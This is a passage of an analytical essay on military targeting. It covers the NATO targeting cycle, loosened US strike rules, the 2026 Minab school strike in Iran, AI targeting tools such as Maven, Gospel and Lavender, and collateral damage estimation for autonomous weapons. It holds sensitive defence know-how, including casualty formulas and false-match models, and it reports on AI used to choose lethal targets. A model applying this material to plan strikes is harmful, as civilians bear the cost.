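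The overall death toll also cannot show how many people died because of the new limits, because the military was fighting a much larger war than before and its growing use of software to recommend targets may also have increased the number of strikes. But if the investigation is right, the new limits let officers approve strikes that they would earlier have had to refuse or refer upwards, even though the aircraft and bombs were the same.

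### American rules in 2025 and 2026

The United States changed its approval levels first. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive easing White House oversight of airstrikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields. He signed it at a meeting in Germany with the leaders of US Africa Command. Commanders no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*. CBS News first reported the directive, citing anonymous officials, and Hegseth confirmed the report in a post that read "Correct."

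The directive also widened the range of people commanders could target. Under Biden, strikes had typically concentrated on the senior leaders of terrorist organisations. Air Force Times reports that targets must still already have an official terrorist designation. Like NATO's target sets, a designation limits the category of target but leaves the decision on each strike to the commander.

A defence official told CBS News that the new process could weaken armed groups faster but "inherently raises the risk of flawed decisions" and of civilian casualties. American strikes in Somalia rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, according to counts by the New America think tank cited by ProPublica. The directive was probably not the only cause, because the administration also wanted a more aggressive campaign. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians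 worldwide in 2025, but this figure excludes the strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The total also does not show how many of these deaths the older rules would have prevented.

In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Hegseth publicly promoted looser rules of engagement. At a briefing on 2 March, recorded in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, he promised "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". Two days later he said that he and the president had personally granted these authorities. These statements show that the leadership wanted commanders to have wide freedom, but they don't show which restrictions it removed, and the text of the rules is secret.

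The same briefing shows how far removed political approval is from the choice of individual targets. Hegseth described the mission as destroying Iran's missiles, missile production, navy "and other security infrastructure", a broad phrase that could cover many targets. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, quoted President Trump's final order: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." American and allied forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, after months and sometimes years of planning, so people other than Trump must have chosen most of them.

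Hegseth's case for fewer restrictions comes partly from his service as an infantry officer. In the New York Times article *Pete Hegseth boasts of 'maximum' engagement from US in Iran*, Savage summarises Hegseth's 2024 memoir, which argued that strict standards for opening fire had put his soldiers in greater danger. This is a serious argument for a platoon under threat, but it is weaker for a missile strike planned months ahead, where another check may take time but need not expose anyone to enemy fire. Retired commanders also told Savage that the restrictions serve American interests, because killing civilians alienates allies and creates enemies.

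### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Iranian officials said the attack killed about 175 civilians, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base and had once been part of it. According to officials who described the preliminary findings of the American military's investigation to the Times, the United States was responsible and the strike relied on outdated intelligence. The officials did not know why nobody had double-checked the intelligence.

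If those findings hold, the strike could have happened even with every political limit working as intended. The navy was an approved type of target, the base belonged to the navy, and the president had authorised the operation. A minister asked to personally approve the strike would probably have seen a file describing a naval building. Even a limit of zero civilian deaths might not have stopped it, because people who mistake a school for a military building may expect no civilians inside.

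Looser rules may still have contributed. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual allows policymakers to demand more certainty about a target than the law requires, and a commander can apply such a policy by ordering analysts to confirm a building's use with recent images. Savage treats the strictness of those requirements as the central issue at Minab, but the public record does not yet show what they were. The administration had also dismissed most of the specialists who worked on reducing civilian harm.

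Political leaders and senior commanders can therefore decide which categories of target to attack, on what scale, how much harm to civilians to accept, and how sure their subordinates have to be. But they cannot make a building's identification in the target file correct by approving it; someone has to have checked the building recently enough and with good enough information. When a force sends a weapon to find its own targets within an approved class, the rules protect a mislabelled or misrecognised object only if the weapon, or a person who can still stop it, detects the mistake.

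## How targets are chosen, and the software that helps choose them

A force following NATO's procedure establishes what a building is and whether it may be struck mainly during target development, the second phase of the targeting cycle. Ekelhof divides this phase into five functions.

| Function | What staff start with | Who decides | What comes out | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
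| Target system analysis | Commander's guidance, approved target sets, intelligence on the adversary | Intelligence analysts, sometimes with outside experts | Potential targets and ways to affect them | Striking something the enemy can easily do without |
| Vetting | The intelligence file on each potential target | Intelligence staff | A checked file | A wrong location or function, or facts that have gone out of date |
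| Validation | Vetted targets | Targeting staff with legal and political advisers | Targets that fit the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's aims | Striking a correctly identified object that the force should leave alone |
| Nomination | Validated targets | The air, land, maritime and special operations commands | Proposals for the joint target list | Commands pursuing targets that the joint plan does not need |
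| Prioritisation | The joint target list | The joint force commander, advised by a board | The joint prioritised target list | Spending scarce forces on lesser targets, or overlooking a restriction |

### How a building gets onto a list

Analysts would begin with the enemy's whole supply of shells, from factories and railways to depots and lorries, rather than with the ammunition depot outside the town. They would look for the part whose loss would hurt the enemy most. If the enemy has ten depots but only one rail bridge leading to the front, the bridge may be the better target. This analysis can take months and may need people who know the industry concerned. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a bomb on the wrong spot might start a fire that endangers the population and damages the plant beyond repair.

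NATO does not formally start targeting until the Council has decided to intervene, although the analysis takes months. Member states can do some of this work in peacetime, but studying how to attack a country they are not in conflict with is politically delicate, and they often share the results only under strict limits. NATO members learned in the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and in the campaign against Islamic State that a force can run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. Staff then have to develop new ones during the fighting, when they have the least time to check them.

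Vetting means checking whether the intelligence is correct and whether the target does for the enemy what its file says it does. Analysis takes so long that a file can be out of date by the time a commander uses it. Ekelhof describes a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre. A week later, they may have moved out and local people may have started to return. Vetting therefore has to continue for as long as the target stays on a list, and it is only as reliable as the most recent observation of the target.

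During validation, staff use the vetted description of a target to consider whether the force should strike it. Even if a building described as an ammunition depot does hold shells, they must consider whether destroying it serves the commander's objective, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, how much civilian harm it might cause, and what would happen if they left it alone. They also check the strike against other operations, since friendly special forces might be hiding nearby. Finally, they recheck whether the underlying analysis is accurate and credible. Otherwise, a legal adviser could give sound advice about striking an ammunition depot when the building is actually a grain store.

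The component commands then nominate their validated targets for the joint target list. Ekelhof describes three other lists as subsets of this master list, including the restricted target list and the no-strike list. The restricted target list contains targets that a force may attack only under special conditions, such as using a small weapon because a dam is nearby. The no-strike list names protected objects such as hospitals and embassies, so it is odd to class it as part of a list of targets. It is meant to keep planners from targeting a protected building they do not recognise, but this works only if the building is listed with the correct location.

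The staff and the commander produce the joint prioritised target list from the master list. A working group reviews each target several times before it reaches the commander's board. Ekelhof treats this list as the main product of phase 2, while NATO's current text places it later in the cycle. Besides the order of priority, the list can include the proposed means of attack (lethal or non-lethal), the command responsible, and any restrictions on weapons meant to limit civilian harm.

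### Choosing a target before choosing a weapon

Ekelhof concludes from this procedure that people often make the critical choice of target in phase 2, before they consider any weapon. This is right for a planned strike on a known building such as the depot, because somebody else selected the target before the aircrew found it at the coordinates it was given.

Target and weapon are less separate than claimed, because the prioritised list may already include a proposed means of attack. The claim also does not apply to targets that a force approves only as a class, which an autonomous weapon must still pick out individually.

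Most political and military leaders are unwilling to authorise machines to kill people, and public debate has concentrated on that step. Ekelhof also argues that technologies which determine what people see of the battlefield "can be just as influential, potentially even more so". Suppose a program searches 10,000 hours of drone video and shows analysts 200 clips that it has tagged as military activity. The analysts can discard the clips that show farmers, but they can't recover anything the program left out. If the unseen footage shows children entering a proposed target building every morning, the analysts won't find out, however carefully they review the 200 clips.

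Labels have a similar effect. An analyst who sees a figure marked "combatant" starts with different assumptions than one who sees "man carrying long object", and may trust the label too much, or distrust the whole system and ignore it when it is right.

Errors in target data also spread further than most errors in a weapon. A missile that misidentifies a lorry hits only that lorry, but a wrong entry in a shared database can mislead every planner who consults it, whichever weapon they choose. However, people have more time to notice an early error than one made after launch, when there may be no time at all. Software that supports intelligence can therefore matter more than software in the weapon, depending on whether anyone later re-examines the target using new evidence.

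### Project Maven

The American military's best-known attempt to use such software in targeting, Project Maven, began in 2017 as a way to review drone video. The Pentagon set up the project, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, because its drones were recording far more than its staff could view. Ekelhof reports that one person watching continuously would have needed 24 years to view the footage from 2008 alone. When Maven launched, each video feed still required at least three technicians, and analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the data. They spent about 80 percent of their time on routine tasks such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets.

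The modest first task for Maven's software was to find and label relevant activity in video from the campaign against Islamic State. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, wanted a manageable problem that would "show early wins" before the Pentagon tried anything larger. One candidate for the next step was target system analysis, which no military software performed in 2018. Software in a separate intelligence project was learning what mobile missile launchers normally look like, so that it could alert analysts when one moved into a threatening posture.

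Google was an early partner but left after employees protested. The system later passed to Palantir, an American data company, and grew from a video tool into a working map for headquarters. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project, calls it "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. It shows white dots on a map and gives each dot's coordinates and elevation, what is there, and whether it is friend or foe.

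In 2024, before the Iran war, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that a US Army corps using Maven had needed about 20 people to match the targeting output of a cell of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Manson reported for Bloomberg the same year that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with roughly 60 percent for Maven, and less than 30 percent for Maven in snow. AI has progressed rapidly in the more than two years since, so the recognition figures are a poor guide to the current system. But even with better recognition, if a hundredth of the people produce the same number of targets, each of them has to answer for about a hundred times as many.

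NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for its operational command, so the system is now directly relevant to the alliance's targeting cycle as well.

In 2026 the United States used Maven on a much larger scale. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose weapons for them. Software first used for the initial sorting of intelligence was now also helping to prioritise targets and match weapons to them. According to Democracy Now!, the Trump administration said American forces struck 11,000 targets, though Maven may not have proposed all of them.

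The system also included a large language model. The New York Times (2026), in its report on the Minab inquiry, describes how Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, works with Maven. Unlike image recognition software, such a model can read many written reports and condense them for an officer. Its mistakes could also be harder to notice. If image recognition software confuses a lorry with a tank, someone can check the picture. But a fluent summary might omit that the latest report on a building is ten years old, and nothing on the screen would look wrong.

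Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, praised AI tools for sifting vast amounts of data in seconds, but added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in remarks quoted by see.mv, a Maldivian news site. That assurance covers the approval of a strike, but it does not address Ekelhof's worry about how much the person approving it can know about what the software has left out.

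### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's software has drawn more detailed reporting than Maven, although the best-known accounts, from 2023 and 2024, describe the first months of the war in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that during the fighting of May 2021 its new system produced 100 a day, and the air force attacked half of them.

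*Lavender*, an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, using signs such as sharing a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

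By the same account, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. The military then approved it for wide use about two weeks into the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Armed groups in Gaza had no women in these roles, so a female target indicated a mistake.

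If the 90 percent figure held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have gone through the list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At ten minutes each, it would have taken more than 6,000 hours. In 20 seconds, an officer can notice a woman's voice on the telephone but can hardly find out that a man's phone used to belong to somebody else.

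The error rate is less reliable than it looks. It reflects how often intelligence staff agreed with the system, and they may have relied on some of the same data. It also depends on the score at which the military chose to mark someone, so a sample taken at one threshold does not give the error rate at another. A lower threshold produces more targets, but the added people are those whose classification is least certain. Abraham's sources said that the threshold changed, and that when a Hamas operative was defined broadly, the system began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

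When the article appeared in April 2024, the Israeli military denied much of this in a statement to The Guardian. It said that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently under the law and the military's own directives.

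These accounts disagree more about what officers did with the tool's output than about whether the tool existed. Officers can use a database of signs of membership as a starting point for an investigation, or they can treat it as a list to approve almost automatically. The directives the military cites show which of these it required. The six anonymous officers describe what they saw, but their accounts can't establish what the whole intelligence service did, and the 20-second figure may not be an average.

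Michael Biesecker, Sam Mednick and Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen sharply after October 2023, and they gave examples of errors in the data. An Israeli intelligence officer told them that a machine translation from Arabic had confused the word for part of a rocket launcher with the word for "payment". The officer happened to notice the mistake, which could have put people discussing money on a target list. In another case, a spreadsheet titled "finals" was attached to several people's files as incriminating evidence, but it listed about 1,000 pupils taking exams. The military told the reporters that AI made its intelligence work more accurate and that officers still reviewed targets independently. The exam list supports the worry about labels, since anyone who opened the spreadsheet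 and could read it would have seen what it was, but it doesn't provide an error rate for Lavender or Gospel.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Errors in target data led to mistaken strikes long before anyone used AI to process the data. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber aimed satellite-guided bombs at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its target data was wrong. The bombs hit the building they were aimed at and killed three people.

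George Tenet, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), explained the error to the intelligence committee of the House of Representatives that July. The CIA had wanted to strike the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency and had the correct street address, but did not know where on the street the building stood. An intelligence officer estimated its position by comparing house numbers on nearby streets, a technique soldiers learn for navigating on land. Tenet said the technique could give an approximate location but nobody should use it to aim a bomb. The procurement agency was about 300 metres from the estimated position.

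The next checks should have identified the building at those coordinates as protected, but they missed it because the embassy had moved in 1996 and none of the databases that the military and intelligence agencies used to validate targets showed its new location. Reviewers who compared the target with the no-strike data found no conflict because that data, like the maps, lacked the new location. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, but no one consulted anyone who knew the building. One intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues before the strike, but it went ahead.

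China rejected this explanation and regarded the attack as deliberate. If Tenet's account is correct, the analysis of the target system was sound, since an arms procurement headquarters was a plausible military target. By his account, the mistake was made during vetting, and those validating the target then approved the strike based on a description of a different building.

### The target file at Minab

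The school at Minab appears to have been the reverse case, in which the target file had the right location but an outdated description of the building there. CNN reported in March 2026, citing two people briefed on the preliminary findings, that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence body. The Washington Post (2026) and Reuters (2026) also traced the strike to a probable error in target data. These reports appeared at about the same time and may share sources.

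According to Just Security, the agency's classification of the building as a legitimate target dated from when the site was part of the naval base. Satellite images show that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Bright paint and playgrounds were also added. The change had been visible from above for roughly a decade, so this failure is harder to excuse than one involving a hospital that changes hands in a week.

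More serious details emerged in July. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, a note had also identified the site as a school. A letter to the Pentagon released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) also raises the problem of an analyst's note stored in a tool that did not connect to the others, and asks how staff vetted and validated the target. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT said that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

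If these reports are right, the American system already contained the information needed to save the school. One part had an old label, another had a correction, and a third had a warning about the label's age. Vetting is supposed to bring these together. The reports do not yet establish who was responsible for doing that, or who decided to go ahead without it.

Cooper told Congress in May that the school was "located on an active IRGC [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] cruise missile base" and that the case was "more complex than the average strike". Al-Monitor (2026) quotes Iran's foreign ministry calling the statement a "baseless fabrication". Even if the base was active, that would not make a separate school building a military target or explain why planners aimed at it, though it might explain why they wanted to strike the block.

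A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that American forces had aimed at the school, and that neither a stray missile nor damage from a strike on the compound explained its destruction, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators considered the American forces reckless. The forces may have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school, as the leaked findings suggest. The White House and State Department rejected the report. By then the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its own inquiry, which Central Command had received in April.

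### Whether AI had a part in it

Many people immediately suspected AI. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites people familiar with the matter who said AI was not the cause. That report was early and relied on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has published nothing to confirm it, but later evidence mostly supports it. The wrong classification came from the Defense Intelligence Agency's records and, as Belgrade shows, could have misled a planner working with paper maps.

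Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow a question, and that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make legal and military judgements. The plausible part of this argument is that producing targets faster with software raises the number of mistaken strikes, even if the software adds no errors of its own. A force that strikes 11,000 targets with an error in one file per thousand will make eleven mistaken strikes. The software may also present an old record in a new and more convincing form.

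The argument is harder to apply to Minab, because the naval base was a fixed site and the campaign's planners had months to look at it. A shortage of time on the first day of the war does not explain why nobody had corrected a classification about ten years out of date. Somebody could still have skipped the final check because there were a thousand other targets that day, and the word "expediency" suggests something like this, but the public evidence does not connect any such decision to Maven or Claude.

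The Decoder reports that some targeting specialists want software to check target lists against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. The Defense Intelligence Agency is also moving from its old target database to a newer one, but the move is behind schedule. A comparison with a public map might well have flagged the school at Minab, and it would be easy to run on every target. But the platform had reportedly already raised a warning there, and officials were able to proceed anyway. To prevent this, a new alert would need to keep the target off the prioritised list until a named person had looked at a recent image of the building.

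## Choosing the weapon and estimating the harm

Once the ammunition depot outside the town is on the prioritised list, staff work out how to attack it. This happens in phase 3 of NATO's cycle and involves two tasks that, as Ekelhof notes, people often confuse. Weaponeering means calculating what type and quantity of weapon, lethal or not, would have the intended effect on the target. Collateral damage estimation means predicting what the attack would do to civilians and civilian objects nearby. Their aims often conflict, because a bigger bomb is more likely to destroy the depot but also more likely to kill people in the houses next to it. In phase 4 the commander chooses between the options.

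### Matching a weapon to the target

Staff first ask whether the target suits air, land, maritime or special operations forces, and whether they need force at all. They then discard any weapon that cannot achieve the effect or cannot meet the legal and operational limits. According to Roorda, weapons that find their own targets go through the same comparison. The remaining weapons become options for the commander.

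Doctrine calls for choosing the target before the weapon, but Roorda writes that when weapons are scarce, it is not uncommon for commanders to choose targets to suit the weapons they have. This could matter for autonomous weapons, because a force that has bought hundreds of drones built to hunt radars has a reason to look for radars to attack.

Software has helped with this work for years. Ekelhof mentions an automated weaponeering program, the Capability Analysis Tool, and another called DCiDE for estimating collateral damage. Maven now covers much more of the job. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets available for a strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, selects one and orders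 the strike from the same screen. Klare reports that in Iran the system also generated courses of action that covered the direction of attack and the munitions.

The user still chooses, but from a list ranked by someone else's criteria. Maven also displays information about civilian populations, according to CSIS. But if expected harm does not affect the ranking, the quickest option comes first and an officer has to argue for a slower one. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, it remains unclear how much human oversight there is of these functions in Iran.

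### How the American estimate works

The most detailed public account of collateral damage estimation is the Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The Pentagon has since replaced it with a classified version, so details may have changed.

The method starts with a distance called the "collateral effects radius", which engineers calculate for each weapon by combining the reach of the blast and fragments with the likely error in where the weapon lands. An analyst looks for houses, schools and other civilian objects within that distance of the target. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next of five levels, which uses more specific information and usually places more restrictions on the attack.

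| Level | What the analyst uses | What a "low" result requires of the force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius that covers almost every conventional American weapon | Nothing further |
| 2 | A radius for guided weapons in general | A guided weapon |
| 3 | A radius for a particular warhead and fuse | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | A radius adjusted for how nearby buildings are constructed | Usually a fuse that delays the explosion until the warhead is underground or inside the target |
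| 5 | An estimate of civilian casualties | Often an attack only at certain times of day |

People may still get hurt when the estimated harm is "low." At the first three levels, the radius ends where an unprotected person standing in the open would have a less than 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 uses blast damage to buildings instead, on the assumption that civilians are indoors.

Planners can reduce the expected harm in several ways, though some only shift it elsewhere. A delayed fuse lets the ground or the target building absorb the fragments, but the explosion throws debris from the crater. An explosion in the air spares nearby buildings but puts anyone outdoors at greater risk. Planners can also shift the aim point or choose the direction of attack, since most of the lethal effects occur ahead of the warhead along its path. Each added restriction makes the mission more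 likely to fail or puts the crew in more danger. The Joint Staff presents the method as a way to balance those risks against the risk to civilians.

At level 5 the analyst calculates a number for each affected building:

*Casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The casualty factor for a building is 1 if any part of it lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if it lies only in the outer half. For example, a block of flats near the depot might have 12,000 square feet of floor space, with 6,000 inside the radius, all in the outer half. With invented densities of four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day, the estimate is 6 × 4 × 0.25 = 6 casualties at night and 6 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.5, rounded up to 2, by day. If the rules of engagement set a cut-off of five, the analyst records the target as low, with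 the restriction "Day attack only".

If the building were only a few metres closer, so that one corner crossed into the inner half, the casualty factor would rise to 1 and the estimates would become 24 and 6. Both exceed the cut-off, so the strike would need approval from the defence secretary or the president unless they had delegated it. The method needs simple steps like this jump in the casualty factor so that many analysts can apply it quickly and consistently, but its results look more exact than they are. The Joint Staff warns against ever presenting them as a precise casualty count.

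### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Staff acknowledges several gaps in the method. It assumes that weapons, including their guidance, work as designed. It leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as passing drivers and pedestrians. It also leaves out secondary explosions, because nobody can measure or predict them consistently. These could be the largest danger at the depot, where a bomb that would otherwise only break windows in the nearest street might set off thousands of shells. The commander has to allow for that risk separately, because the estimate doesn't include it.

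The biggest gap may be the target's identity. According to a footnote in the 2015 text, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. An analyst who estimates harm must confirm that someone has identified the target, but does not identify it. The calculation then includes people around the target, and those inside only if the file shows that the place also has a civilian use or that civilians are there.

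As a safeguard, analysts must tell the commander about the added risk if they cannot base the estimate on images less than 90 days old. Somebody studying recent images of the Minab school to estimate harm to its neighbours could have noticed the playground. It is not publicly known whether anyone did so.

Even when a target is correctly identified, it is hard to know how accurate the harm estimates are. Defense Daily cites analysts who say the United States has never calibrated its process against the results of actual strikes, despite calls to do so in 2010 and 2018. Calibration could reveal errors in either direction, including cases where planners expect too much harm and hold back needlessly. Defense Daily also reports the Pentagon's response that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. These positions are compatible, because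 planners can have excellent data on how far fragments fly and still misjudge how many people are at home.

The RAND Corporation studied the battle for Raqqa, where American and Kurdish forces drove out Islamic State. According to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), RAND found that the Pentagon had followed its procedures, which go beyond what the law requires, but still did too little to prevent avoidable harm. Conditions in the city and a lack of good intelligence were the main causes of civilian casualties.

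For dynamic targets, there may be no time for a certified analyst in a headquarters to estimate the harm. Aircrew or soldiers directing air strikes can then make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Staff calls this a degraded mode that increases risk. Even field estimates may not be feasible in a large war. *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, a Just Security article by writers with military experience, cautions that many procedures for protecting civilians would be unworkable against an opponent of similar strength.

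### What the commander has to decide

The estimate helps with only the civilian harm side of the proportionality judgement. It does not measure how much the enemy needs the depot, so the same six casualties might be acceptable to destroy the only store of shells for an imminent offensive but plainly excessive to destroy a shed holding a few crates.

The Joint Staff leaves that judgement to the commander and adds that other factors, such as the objective or the danger to friendly forces, may outweigh the estimate. Similarly, the foreword to the collateral damage manual from the French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes the method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". This is legally sensible, because a calculation cannot decide proportionality. But it also means that a defender of distributed control cannot cite the estimate as a limit in itself. The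 estimate becomes a limit only when an order attaches a consequence to the number, for example by sending the decision to a higher level of command.

American doctrine dropped the casualty cut-off value in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told the publication that such a value, or something like it, forces discussion of how much civilian harm is acceptable. Commanders can still discuss this without a set value, but they have less reason to.

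In American planning, a lawyer also advises the commander on the consequences of the possible strikes (Defense One, 2026). In NATO's phase 4, the joint force commander gives final approval to the priorities and assigns a weapon or unit to each target. Any restrictions go with the order. For the block of flats, these would include the warhead, the fuse and "Day attack only". The commander's approval no longer covers the mission if it is delayed until after dark.

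The Joint Staff calls these estimates "perishable" because people move and new intelligence arrives. It also requires analysts to tell the commander about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any measures to reduce harm. A commander who gives approval after seeing only "low" on a slide does not know what would make that estimate wrong.

### Setting limits on a weapon that picks its own targets

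All of this is easiest when staff know which object they intend to hit. If the commander sends an autonomous weapon to find enemy rocket launchers in a valley, staff have no single point from which to measure the radius.

The American method offers a partial solution. For moving targets, it lets analysts draw the radius around nearby civilian buildings instead of the target, and treat a strike as low-risk while the target stays outside those circles. Planners could program the same circles into an autonomous weapon as no-fire areas. This would keep the blast away from those buildings wherever the weapon found a launcher, but it would not stop the weapon from mistaking a civilian lorry on an open road for a launcher. The casualty estimate does not account for passing traffic either.

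Roorda's account is more useful here because it asks what the person making the decision knows. Before letting a weapon go, that person needs to know at least five things:

1. the situation at the time of the decision;
2. how the weapon should function and what effects it should have;
3. how the situation might change before those effects occur;
4. how accurate the intelligence behind these assessments is;
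5. what the law and the orders require.

A decision-maker who is not convinced that the effects will stay within those requirements should postpone the attack and keep planning, or cancel it. Many of the restrictions Roorda suggests make one of the first four easier to know. Planners can assign more specific targets and choose target types that do not look like civilian objects in the area. They can make the area smaller and the operation shorter, especially by cutting the time between the decision and its effect. They can use the weapon only in uncluttered surroundings, gather more intelligence or check its accuracy further, and avoid operations that lead to dynamic targeting. They can set up a perimeter to stop the situation from changing, or warn civilians to leave. They can also test the weapon, reprogram it or choose a different one.

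Many of these measures have drawbacks. A warning alerts the launcher crews as well as the farmers, and a perimeter needs troops, whom the force may have been trying not to risk. Good intelligence may leave little need for the weapon to select the target itself, because if a force can watch the valley closely enough to know about every vehicle in it, a person could probably pick out the launcher.

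### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers shows what area and time contribute. It applies to a system that can strike repeatedly. "Wrongful" here means only that the system hits a civilian vehicle, not that anyone broke the law.

*Expected wrongful strikes = (civilian vehicles present + vehicles entering during the search) × chance that the system inspects each one × false-match rate*

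The false-match rate is the share of inspected civilian vehicles that the system mistakes for targets. Suppose the valley contains 10 civilian vehicles and 8 more drive in during the search. If the system inspects each vehicle with a probability of 0.8 and wrongly matches 1 in 100 of those it inspects, the expected number of wrongful strikes per mission is 18 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.144, or about one every seven missions.

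The planners then cut the search box to a fifth of its area and the search time to a quarter. If traffic is spread evenly, 2 vehicles are in the box at the start. A square box with a fifth of the area has about 45 percent of the original boundary, so about 0.9 vehicles enter during the shorter search (8 × 0.45 × 0.25). The expected number of wrongful strikes falls to about 0.023 per mission (2.9 × 0.8 × 0.01), or one in about 43 missions. The weapon is no better than before, and no one watches it during the search. Planning alone has cut the expected harm by more than four-fifths, which is the strongest argument for distributed control.

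Part of that gain depends on not repeating the mission, because a limit on each mission does not limit the total across a campaign. If the commander wants to search the whole valley and sends the system into five small boxes one after another, the total is about 0.116, only a fifth less than for the single large search. Small boxes still help, since staff can skip the busiest ones and stop after a mistake.

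The model can make the harm look smaller in other ways too. It counts vehicles rather than the people in them, and an average can hide how mistakes cluster. A system that confuses one type of bus with a launcher may hit every bus in a convoy. A weapon with a single warhead could not do that, so the formula would overstate its number of strikes.

### When nobody knows the false-match rate

Planners can reduce the number of vehicles by drawing a smaller box and choosing a quiet hour, but these steps don't reduce the false-match rate. Planners have to learn that rate from tests, and it may differ between the test range and the valley. Snow may cover the features the software relies on, or local farmers' lorries may carry irrigation pipes that look like launch tubes.

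If the true rate in this valley is 0.2 instead of the 0.01 the planners believed, even the small box gives 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.46 wrongful strikes per mission. That is three times the figure for the large box at a rate of 0.01. If the planners know only that the rate is between 0.001 and 0.2, their estimate for the small box ranges from about 0.002 to 0.46. A commander who approves the mission because of the 0.023 figure is therefore relying on a guess about the rate.

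The planners could assume the worst, that the system will attack every vehicle it inspects. To get back to 0.023, they would then need an average of 0.029 civilian vehicles in the box over the whole search, which means the valley would have to be practically empty. A guarded fence around a minefield works the same way, by keeping civilians out so that the mines do not have to recognise anyone. But when civilians may be present and nobody knows how the weapon will respond to them, more planning cannot replace the judgement that people gave up by letting the weapon select targets. Someone has to observe the target before the strike and be able to call it off, or the force has to use another weapon.

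Roorda's own rule leads to the same answer, since a decision-maker in that position would lack the second of the five things and should not go ahead. If defenders of distributed control apply this test honestly, their approach therefore rules out using a weapon among civilians when nobody knows how often it will mistake them for targets in those surroundings. It would not rule out letting a machine with a known, low error rate choose the target, which many critics also want to forbid.

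Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) makes predictability central to control for similar reasons. In that framework, understanding the weapon, understanding the environment and limiting the context of use all make the outcome more predictable, but they are poor substitutes for one another. Limiting the context helps greatly when people understand the weapon, but otherwise helps only in nearly empty places.

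### Why a better weapon may need tighter limits

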